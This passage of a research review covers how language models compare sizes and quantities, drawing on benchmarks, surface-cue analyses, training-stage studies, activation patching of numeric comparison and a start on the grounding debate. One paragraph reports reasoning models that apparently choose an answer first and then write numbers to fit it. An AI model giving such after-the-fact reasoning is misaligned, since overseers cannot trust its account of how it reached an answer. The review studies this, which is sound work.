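A model earns half a point if target 1 is more probable after context 1 than after context 2, and another half if the reverse holds for target 2. Knowing that crates are usually bigger than balls doesn't help, because each comparison is between two probabilities of the same target. Word association doesn't help either, because the two contexts contain the same words. A model that ignores the context scores 50%.

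EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge, and Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. Two areas involve comparisons or amounts:

| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical relations, such as "bigger than" | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Quantities, such as having enough of something | 73% | 82% | 99% |

Physical relations were the second hardest area for the models, after spatial relations such as left and right. The figures include relations other than size, so they don't show how well the models handled "bigger" alone. To answer the example, a model has to know that taking up more space means being bigger, but unlike in the earlier tests, it doesn't need to know how big the objects are. RoBERTa-Large could recall many sizes in 2019, while much larger models in 2024 still had trouble with simple inferences of this kind.

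The results above come from the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. When Ivanova and colleagues instead asked the models to rate each combination from 1 to 5, many kept giving the same number, so the scoring rules again made a large difference. Ties earned half a point, which kept these models near 50%. With ties counted as wrong, MPT-7B fell to 2%, and the best model, Llama-3-70B, scored 59%.

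### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

These tests all used older models, and there appears to be no published test of today's leading models on the relative size of everyday objects from text alone. Recent studies have tested related comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues used named rivers and cities, whose lengths and populations often appear in text as figures. Russin and colleagues included the body mass of animals among their familiar quantities, but mainly to study how accuracy changes with how far apart two items rank.

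The 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about what people see, hear, touch, taste and smell. The best of 30 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people and 25% for guessing. Some questions concern relative size, but they are grouped with questions about folded rectangles and rotated numerals, and object size has no separate score. In *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) probed models for the size people associate with words, including abstract ones such as "love" as well as objects such as "spaceship". Their probes sorted single words by size and did not compare pairs of objects.

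The newest results come from tests with pictures. *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (2026) asked models which of two pictured ants had the longer antennae, legs or other parts, or whether they were about equal. Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, was right about 90% of the time for legs but only 57% for antennae and 39% for mandibles. Guessing would give 33%. Its score for mandibles rose to 56% when it could reason before answering. The instructions told the models to use only what they could see, so the test measures perception of particular ants. A low score doesn't rule out general knowledge of size, such as that an elephant is bigger than a mouse.

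Current models would probably get few easy pairs wrong, since some much weaker models did well. But a perfect score would no longer show that text is enough, because many current models also train on images. A model that ranks a suitcase as larger than a trophy may have learned this partly from photographs. Researchers study how much images add by comparing paired models. Current models' training data may also include the older tests, which are available online. Ivanova and colleagues put EWoK behind access controls to reduce this risk. RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 therefore remain more useful as evidence about text alone, even though newer models would almost certainly outscore them.

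## Rivers, cities and mountains: stored numbers against surface cues

A model that rates a trophy as larger than a suitcase may never have learned their sizes, or it may have learned them but not used them. It is hard to tell which, because everyday objects have no published sizes. Rivers have published lengths, so a researcher can ask a model for the length of each river as well as which of two is longer. Lehmann and colleagues did this with ten open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights.

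They covered ten quantities, including the lengths of rivers, the heights of mountains and buildings, the populations of cities and countries, and the hotness of chilli peppers. They chose the entities with the most-viewed web pages. They paired each one with a random entity from the lower half of the ranking and another from the upper half, so that the pairs ranged from near-ties to easy cases.

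### Three scores for the same pairs

Lehmann and colleagues scored each model in three ways:

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of direct comparisons that are right.
- **Numerical accuracy** is the share of pairs that the model's own figures put in the right order.
- **Internal consistency** is the share of direct comparisons that agree with those figures.

The table works through five pairs of invented rivers, with lengths in kilometres.

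| Pair | True lengths | Lengths the model gives | River it calls longer | Comparison right? | Figures in right order? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch | 900, 300 | 800, 400 | Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar, Dogwood | 500, 700 | 450, 600 | Cedar | No | Yes | No |
| Elm, Fir | 250, 1,100 | 300, 1,000 | Elm | No | Yes | No |
| Hazel, Ivy | 640, 600 | 500, 650 | Hazel | Yes | No | No |
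| Juniper, Larch | 150, 400 | 200, 350 | Larch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy is 60%, numerical accuracy 80% and internal consistency 40%. Every length the model gives is wrong, but the lengths still put four of the five pairs in the right order.

A comparison has only two possible answers, so whenever the model's comparison contradicts its figures, exactly one of them is right. In the example, they contradict each other three times, and the figures are right twice. Numerical accuracy is higher than pairwise accuracy only if the figures are right in most of these cases.

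The real models' numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than their pairwise accuracy, so they would usually have done better by comparing the numbers they gave when asked. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than guessing. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always. The numbers from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ordered the pairs more accurately than those from much bigger models, but the two models did worse than the bigger ones when asked to compare directly.

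Some details of the scoring favour the figures over the pairwise answers. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each figure in three wordings and kept the answer the model was most confident in, whereas pairwise accuracy is an average over all twelve prompts. They also dropped pairs when a model gave no usable answer. Llama3-8B failed to give a figure about 11% of the time, and nearly half the time for one of the ten quantities, so its numerical accuracy may be overstated. Mistral-7B failed less than 1% of the time, so missing figures can't explain its result.

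### Order, fame and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues that might have influenced the models' answers if the models weren't comparing their figures: which item the question names first, which is more famous (measured by page views), and which has a name more closely associated with words such as "longest". They used embeddings to measure this association, much as Grand and colleagues had done with animals.

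Fame is often a reasonable guide to which item is larger. The more famous item was the larger one in 61% of the river pairs and 68% of the country pairs. For buildings, fame did no better than chance. For chemical elements, the more famous one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known. Association gave the correct answer for 54% of river pairs. In one error, it ranked the Mystic River (113 km) as longer than the Bega River (256 km).

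People use a similar shortcut, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the recognition heuristic. If they have heard of only one of two cities, they guess that it is the bigger one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that people rely on recognition more where it is a better guide.

Because fame and size go together, a model that knows the lengths of rivers will often pick the more famous one anyway. Lehmann and colleagues removed this overlap by balancing their set of comparisons for the three cues and for whether the model's own figures put the pair in the right order. These four yes-or-no features divide the answers into 16 groups, and the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest.

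The method discards a lot of data. It kept 4,224 of Llama3-8B's 18,237 answers for rivers, but only 96 of 4,699 for countries. That leaves six country answers per group, too few to say much about countries on their own.

### How much each cue matters

To measure the effect of a cue, Lehmann and colleagues used the risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

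If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river is the more famous one and 50% of the time when it isn't, the risk ratio for fame is 60/50, or 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for a model that is right 40% of the time when the cue misleads.

| Cue | Risk ratio | Accuracy when the cue helps, if it is 40% otherwise |
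|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B | About 80% |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 | 44% to 50% |
| Association | About 1.05 to 1.15 | 42% to 46% |
| The model's own figures | About 1.5 for the largest models | About 60% |

In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the items mattered even more than whether the model's own figures were right. Some models favoured the first item and others the second.

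The ratio of 1.5 for the largest models' own figures is modest. A model that always followed its figures would be right on exactly the pairs where they were right, which would make the ratio infinite. But the figures can change with the wording of the question, so they are a noisy measure of what a model has stored, and noise pulls the ratio toward 1.

Risk ratios are also hard to compare between models. A gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.25 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only 1.125 if it starts at 80%. Lehmann and colleagues warn about this, and the warning applies to their own claim that the models' figures matter more as models grow, which their other analyses support better than the risk ratios do.

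Balancing the three cues does not control for cues that nobody measured. The effects of fame and association are small enough that a fairly modest unmeasured cue could account for them. Such a cue is much less likely to explain the effect of order, because each model compared the same two rivers in both orders, and no property of the rivers can explain why the answer changed.

### Predicting answers from the cues alone

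Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict each model's answers without using any numbers. They used a logistic regression whose only information about each pair was which item was more famous and which was more associated with words for large things. The regression could also account for a model's tendency to choose the first or second item. It predicted the smallest models' answers better than those models' own figures did, but for the larger models the figures were more accurate predictors.

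For the smallest models, the predictor was right on only 59% of answers from Llama3-1B and 60% from OLMo2-1B. It did better than the models' own figures mainly because those figures predicted the answers even less well. Many of Llama3-1B's answers fitted neither explanation and may be close to random. OLMo2-7B is a clearer case of a model following cues, since the predictor was right on 70% of its answers overall and 81% of those about countries.

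For large models, a fairly high predictor score doesn't show that the models use the cues. The predictor correctly predicted about 70% of Qwen3-32B's answers on countries. But the more famous country is the more populous one in 68% of pairs, so the predictor could score nearly as high on a model that answered every pair correctly from stored populations, without using fame.

The pairs are informative when the cues and a model's figures point to different answers. On these pairs, the two 1-billion-weight models followed the cues more often than their figures, while the larger models followed their figures more often. Answers were mostly right when they followed the figures and mostly wrong when they followed the cues. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B still often followed the cues, which explains how they could have good figures but make poor comparisons.

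### Do larger models choose when to use their figures?

The largest models were more likely to follow their figures when the two figures were far apart. The average gap was 0.79 standard deviations wider in answers that followed the figures than in answers that followed the cues, compared with only about 0.04 for a 1-billion-weight model. Larger models also tended to fall back on cues when their figures were inaccurate or varied with the wording. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models switch between two strategies depending on how reliable their knowledge is, and suggest this may be a kind of awareness of what the model knows.

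A simpler rule would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model takes the difference between the natural logarithms of the two lengths it has stored and adds a bonus of 0.5 for the river named first. If one river is twice as long as the other, the difference is 0.69, so the model picks the longer river in either position. If it is only 1.3 times as long, the difference is 0.26, so the model picks the shorter river whenever that one is named first. The model applies the same rule to both pairs without checking how reliable its figures are, though it would seem to use knowledge for the first pair and a shortcut for the second. Larger models might simply give the lengths more weight. Lehmann and colleagues say that this part of their analysis is descriptive, and it can't distinguish between the two accounts.

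### How the cues develop in training

The ten models had all finished training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how such habits develop by testing saved copies of OLMo-2 models from different points in training. They asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. At each point, they checked whether the model's answers depended most on how often each name had appeared so far, the order in which the names were mentioned, or the true values.

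During training, the models' answers followed name frequency first, then order, then the true values, although some models never reached the last stage. At the earliest saved point, frequency best explained the largest model's answers on 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model was therefore repeating familiar names rather than showing early knowledge of size.

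When comparing the areas of countries, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights kept relying on the order in which the two countries were named. The 13-billion-weight model stopped doing this after about a trillion tokens of text, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion. By the end of this stage of training, the largest model chose the right country in both orders for 78% of pairs.

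Chan and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to test whether the text causes these stages. They mixed ordinary text with sentences that stated which of two countries was larger. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models ended up relying on order. At 0.1% they went through all three stages, and at 1% they went straight from frequency to the right answers. When the researchers chose passages that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models relied much less on frequency and learned to compare sooner. This selection also changes what the text is about, which may account for some of the effect. Still, the result is good evidence that models can use frequency as a shortcut before they have learned any areas, because writers mention some countries more than others.

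### Writing out the figures first

Writing out both lengths before answering should make it easier for a model to use them. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, which can reason in writing before they answer. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency by about as much. The effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the two larger models, but order still strongly influenced Qwen3-1.7B, though less than before.

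Consistency stayed well short of 100%, and one of the printed examples shows why. When asked for each height separately, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis in the United States and 1,686 m for the Grand Colombier in France. When asked which was lower, it put Mount Davis at about 1,482 m and the Grand Colombier at about 1,547 m, and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 m. The answer counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the first pair of heights, although it agrees with the pair the model had just written. Internal consistency can therefore understate how much a reasoning model uses numbers.

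The same example also supports a less favourable reading, that the model settled on an answer first and then produced numbers to fit. It wrote that the Grand Colombier was probably higher before giving the mountain's height. Lehmann and colleagues found many cases in which the model seemed to do this. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar behaviour in commercial models, which sometimes gave different release dates for the same film when the question was reversed. Probes could partly predict the bias toward yes or no before the reasoning began, which is some evidence that the answer came first, though the different wording might instead have led the model to recall a different date.

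### Knowledge held but not used

Nobody can be sure which facts and comparisons the web text used to train a model contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. One model could give everyone's birth month perfectly but could not learn to say whether the month was even-numbered, even after 25,000 examples about other people. Models also did little better than guessing at comparing two people on an attribute with 100 ranked values, even after 2.5 million examples, unless they wrote the facts down first.

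Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that this weakness is inherent to generative language models. That now looks too strong, since the two larger OLMo-2 models learned to compare countries from ordinary text and answered without written steps. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested people who had appeared in biographies but never in a comparison, whereas Chan and colleagues held back only 20% of their country pairs. The small model still learned to compare those pairs, but each country had appeared in many other comparisons. The model could have learned each country's place in the size ranking from those, without using a figure for its area.

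Learning the sizes of things may therefore be largely separate from learning how they rank by size. A sentence that gives a river's length teaches a model to complete similar sentences, but may do little to help it judge which of two rivers is longer. That would explain how a model can give good figures but still compare sizes poorly.

Newer commercial models also fail to use some of what they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them reliably across differently worded questions, some of which asked for the fact in reverse. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65%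 of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The study tested single facts, not comparisons, but its results make it less likely that the problem is confined to small open models. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, describe a similar failure in which models give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but not when writing about his life.

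These results suggest that a model can have usable figures for river lengths and still rely partly on surface cues when it compares rivers. Mistral-7B's figures are good enough to order many pairs correctly, so its wrong comparisons are poor evidence that it lacks the information. Qwen3-32B often follows its figures when fame and association favor the other answer, so surface cues can't explain all its answers. Calling these figures "stored" is a simplification, because each one is itself an answer to a question and can change with the wording. What a model appears to know depends on how researchers test it, as it also does when probes read numbers more accurately than models report them.

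Lehmann and colleagues examined only what the models wrote. They did not change a stored length to see whether the comparison changed too, which would have tested more directly whether the model uses that length. They also used well-known entities with published figures. For trophies and suitcases, the pattern could be reversed, and a model might compare two objects correctly but estimate their sizes poorly, because sentences about packing and carrying imply which object is larger without giving measurements.

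## How a model compares two quantities internally

If a model compares two rivers by their stored lengths, changing one of those lengths inside the model should change its answer. Researchers can make such a change with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

### Copying activations between runs

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. One might ask for the larger of 60 and 10, and the other for the larger of 3 and 10. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second prompt, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. The rest of the second run proceeds as usual.

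effect of the patch = score with the patch − score without it

The score can be the probability of a particular answer. If patching raises the probability of "3" from 0.02 to 0.90, the effect is 0.88, and the copied activations must help determine the answer. A full search is slow because each combination of layer and token needs a separate run. A 36-token prompt in a 28-layer model needs 1,008 runs.

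A patch is stronger evidence than a probe because it tests the model's own computation, whereas a probe can succeed with information that the model doesn't use. For example, in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding a steering direction to the activations at early layers had no effect on the output.

Patching is also limited because it can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Even a successful patch shows only that some activations can change the answer. The model might still reach the same answer without them.

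### Changing a stored birth year

Two studies from 2024 tested properties that models had learned in training. The models are now old, but the experiments are still among the most direct on this question. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activations at the names of 1,000 well-known people or places for each property, then used a form of regression to find the few directions that best predicted the model's answers. In the 13-billion-weight version, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in birth years.

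They next added different amounts of a single direction to the activations around each name. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, and the model's answer changed as follows with one of the directions:

| Amount added | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year given | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 |

The years were in the right order but unevenly spaced. The answers for population jumped much more. The model normally put the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000, but a large enough push raised its answer to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

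Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect as a rank correlation between the amount added and the figure the model gave, where 1 means that the figure always rises as more is added. The average was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The regression predicted elevation worst, accounting for only 43% of the variation, yet elevation was one of the easiest properties to change. How well researchers could read a property from the activations was therefore a poor guide to how well they could control it.

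The changes also affected other properties. Pushing the birth year later tended to push the death year later too, with a correlation of 0.68. That is reasonable, since someone born in 1964 cannot have died in 1950, but many less closely related properties also moved. In the larger model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general direction from small to large and interpret it according to the question. If so, a patch that made an elephant bigger might also make it older or more expensive, so an experiment on object size would have to check other properties too.

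Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use these directions to compare two people. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so moving Messi's birth year back far enough should change the answer from yes to no. The researchers added a birth-year direction to the activations at the second name and counted how often the answer changed. They did the same for death years and the latitudes of places.

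In Llama 3 8B, the birth-year and death-year directions changed far more answers than random directions did. The difference was smaller for latitude. With the best wording, the model had answered only 56% of latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75% for birth and death years. The birth-year result also held for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect comparisons, but its measure is crude because it counts any changed answer, including changes opposite to the one expected. Qwen2.5 7B is also a weak test case. It got at most 58% of the birth-year comparisons right, and under 10% with some wordings, presumably because it often didn't answer yes or no. The experiment tested only whether the value affects the answer, not how the model compares two values.

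### Following 60 and 10 through Qwen2.5-7B

The comparison is easier to study when the prompt contains the numbers, because the model doesn't have to recall them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Michael Hanna and colleagues, who had GPT-2 complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 contains neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into a single number. Neurons in the last four layers raised the probability of every ending above 32 and lowered the rest. Hanna and colleagues could not show that the way GPT-2 arranged numbers internally caused this result.

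In September 2026, a study of a larger model filled much of this gap. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model gets every pair of different two-digit numbers right. They found that it does so in five steps:

1. **Coding each number.** By layer 13 of 28, the activations at "60" have a position along one direction that depends on how large the number is. The activations at "10" have a position along another direction.
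2. **Copying the first number.** In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of 60 to the place where the model has just read 10.
3. **Adding.** The model adds the two codes together. Their directions are nearly at right angles, so the sum keeps both numbers, like a point on a map with 60 as its east–west coordinate and 10 as its north–south coordinate.
4. **Comparing within ranges.** Some neurons in layer 14 respond only when one or both numbers are in a certain range. Others compare the two numbers, but only within such a range.
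5. **Combining.** Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for whether the second number is larger. For 60 and 10 it is not, so the model goes on to give the first number.

In the third step, a single straight line across the map separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. One subtraction would therefore be enough to compare the numbers, as in the small networks that learn a score for each item, but the model combines many local comparisons instead.

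A patch shows what the signal in the last step contains. Given 3 and 10, the model should answer 10. When the researchers copy in the size code from the run with 60 and 10, it answers 3. The patch makes the model treat the first number as the larger one, but the model then looks up the number in that position, which is still 3. If the patch had copied the number itself, the answer would have been 60. Hindupur and colleagues also tested the pair 12 and 61, and when the size code for 99 was copied into the first position, the model answered 12.

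The table shows how often different patches made the model write out in full the smaller number in its prompt, across 400 test cases. In each case, the two prompts differed in either the first number or the second.

| What the patch copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number, at its own position, layer 13 | 94% | Not tested |
| Size of the second number, at its own position, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
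| All activations at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 11.5% |
| All activations at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| Both sizes, at the second number, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Signal for which number is larger, layer 15 | 100% | 65% |

The rise from 0% to 82.5% is evidence for the copying step. The activations at the second number contain no useful information about the first number at layer 13, but they do at layer 14.

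Copying all the activations often did worse than copying one direction, because it also copied digits. Qwen reads "70" as a 7 followed by a 0, and the patch replaced the activations at the last digit. When the researchers copied all the activations at that digit from a run with 55 and 70 into one with 55 and 33, the model answered 30. It had correctly switched to the second number, 33, but replaced the last digit with the 0 from 70. Copying only the size directions mostly avoids this problem, so the model must keep a number's size at least partly separate from its digits.

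The 65% in the last row is harder to explain. Hindupur and colleagues found that direction using prompts that differed in the first number. If it carried all the model's information about which number was larger, it should have worked equally well when the second number differed.

They also set the two coordinates of the map without copying them from another prompt, and the answers changed as the map predicted. This is better evidence than a few successful patches because it tests predictions over a range of values. Then they searched the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15 for those that mattered most and found 12, six in each layer. Holding these 12 at their old values made the patches much less effective.

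Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs these parts, since other parts might do the same job if these were removed. They also learned some of the directions by searching for whatever changed the answer, a method that can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. The test pairs were fairly easy, because the numbers were at least 10 apart and began with different digits. Qwen can also compare 58 and 59, but the researchers did not use patching to test whether it uses the same method for them.

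In earlier work by El-Shangiti and colleagues on the same model, changing birth years stopped having an effect at around layer 16, just after the layer in which Hindupur and colleagues found the finished comparison. Perhaps the model compares people at about the same stage as it compares numbers, so changing a birth year after that has no effect. Neither study shows that the two tasks use the same neurons.

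### Centimetres and metres

Measurements in ordinary text have units, which add a step. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person would probably convert one of them and then compare 110 with 120. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families do something similar. They measured how close each comparison was with logarithms:

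margin = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

The last two terms are the sizes of a centimetre and a metre, in metres. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger, and a margin near zero means the two are close. The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero.

People also find close comparisons harder, so this pattern alone does not show how the models compare quantities. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict the models' preferences from different kinds of information. The results below, for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, give the share of variation in its preferences that each kind of information explained.

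| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each length converted to a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

For close comparisons, two simple cues, the difference in numbers and the difference in units, predicted the model's preferences far better than the true lengths did. The cues agree for 9 km and 3 m but conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit. The model's answer seems to depend on the balance between the cues, which works for most pairs but fails when they nearly cancel out. Changing the activations along directions for these two differences also shifted the answers more effectively than using directions for the converted lengths, which supports this account.

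These small models answered without written reasoning, and writing out the conversion would probably prevent most of the errors. But the result shows that a model can usually choose the longer of two lengths without putting both on one scale, so the method Qwen2.5-7B uses for plain numbers may not apply to measurements, let alone to objects.

### Magnitudes that do not reach the answer

In February 2026, Yuchi and colleagues found that probes of small models were more than 90% accurate, while the models' own answers were at most 70% accurate. This gap appeared only when a question mixed ordinary and scientific notation. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

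The gap may arise partly because the information appears too late. The most accurate probes for scientific notation were near the last layer, where the model has little computation left to use that information. Probes on the first three layers were much less accurate, but their accuracy was a good predictor of which models answered best.

The model also seems to encode the two notations in partly separate ways. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa. A probe trained on both could decode both, but that doesn't mean the model itself puts them on one scale.

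Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models further on such questions, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the training also rewarded activations that a probe could read, the average rose to 95%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with the extra reward. Better internal codes therefore seem to help a model answer. However, the training changed the models' weights, so it does not show how the original models used, or failed to use, the information they had.

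### Are magnitudes spaced logarithmically?

People judge quantities largely by ratio. They find it easier to tell 10 from 20 than 110 from 120, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. A logarithmic scale would explain this, because it puts 10 as far from 100 as 1 is from 10.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B space quantities logarithmically. The study measured how far apart the models' activations were for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and for sets of durations and distances. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than equal spacing in all 16 of the later layers, for all three kinds of quantity. For numbers in Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation at the best layers, compared with 14% to 32% for equal spacing. A later check on Qwen2.5 7B found the same pattern for numbers.

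Small numbers are much more common than large ones in web text, and Cacioli suggests that this could be enough to produce the spacing. The explanation is plausible, but Cacioli did not test it by training models on text with different number frequencies.

The logarithmic spacing predicted the models' answers poorly. On questions such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight", Llama was right 79% of the time and did better when the ratio between the numbers was larger, as people do. Mistral was right 75% of the time, but its answers depended more on the absolute difference. For durations and distances, neither model did better than guessing, even though the spacing was just as clear.

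Mixed units may explain the failures on durations and distances. The questions mixed seconds with hours and metres with kilometres, and the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not especially similar. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not. The models might therefore be able to compare durations but fail to convert between units.

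Cacioli also pushed activations along a magnitude direction while Llama compared numbers. At layer 5, where the logarithmic spacing was weaker, this changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random direction. The spacing therefore seemed to matter less to the answer in the layer where it was clearest. As with the birth years, the push at layer 23 may have come after the model had made the comparison. The result is tentative because Cacioli estimated a direction with 4,096 coordinates from only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well.

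Besides logarithmic spacing, activations can also contain waves that repeat at fixed intervals, much as the last digit repeats every ten numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that models from several families code numbers this way, in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. The two findings are compatible, since a model could use the waves for exact arithmetic and a single direction for size. Hindupur and colleagues found that number codes in Qwen lie along a curve, but that the model needs only one straight direction through the curve to compare numbers.

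### From "elephant" to a size

Most of this evidence is about numerals, such as 60, that the prompt supplies. To compare an elephant with something else, the model has to retrieve the elephant's size from its weights, which may not contain a figure for it. The studies of birth years also require retrieval, because they start from names, but texts usually state when famous people were born and seldom state how big trophies and suitcases are.

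The closest researchers have come to tracing a whole comparison is in a small model trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 1,000 made-up entities, each with one of 20 possible values for attributes such as age. The training data included every value and many comparisons, but 10% of the entities appeared in none of the comparisons. Training continued long after the model had learned all its examples, and by the end it could compare those entities too. Patching showed that the model had retrieved both values by layer 5, each at the position of its own entity, and that the later layers compared them and chose a word such as "younger" or "older".

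In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out the values of some entities and gave only comparisons between them and other entities. The model then compared these entities with one another with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%, and it had computed most of the missing values internally. A language model would have to do something similar for a trophy, because text implies a trophy's size through what people do with it.

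Wang and colleagues' training data was much tidier than ordinary text. Each entity was a single token, every statement was true, and comparisons far outnumbered basic facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models trained in the same way on a related task, combining two facts, handled new facts less well than expected.

There is little evidence of how models compare the sizes of everyday objects internally. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) compared models' activations for named objects with people's judgments of how similar the objects are. With a neutral prompt, the correlation for similarity in kind was about 0.7 in two Gemma models. For similarity in size, it was 0.50 to 0.57 in those models and a Qwen model. The activations therefore reflect size, but less strongly than kind. Russin and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they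 erased the direction for US states' populations and made a model's comparisons worse, but state populations are published figures.

No published study appears to trace the whole path from an object's name to a size judgment in a model trained on ordinary text. Such a study could start with the question "Which is bigger, an elephant or a mouse?" Researchers would look for a size code at each name, replace the mouse's code with a whale's, and check whether the answer changes to "a mouse". They would also have to check that the replacement had not changed how the model represents the animal's familiarity, because Lehmann and colleagues found that fame can affect such answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they could then hold the 12 comparison neurons at their values from before the replacement. If the replacement no longer changed the answer, the model would probably be comparing animals with some of the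 same neurons it uses to compare 60 and 10.

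## Text without sight: image-trained models and people blind from birth

Some critics would deny that a text-only model knows what "bigger" means even if researchers traced every step by which it decides that an elephant is bigger than a mouse. Their reason is that nothing in the model's training connects the word to anything outside language. This is the grounding objection, and its best-known version is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020.

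### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding is retrieving *i* from *e*. Intents are about something outside language, but training text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of training on form alone can teach a model these pairs.

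They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. It also could not recognize a coconut placed in front of it.

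The bear question is no longer a good example. When Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but later models give sensible advice. They were trained on far more than two people's messages, including a good deal of text about bears. Picking out a coconut is a better test, because no written reply counts as doing it.

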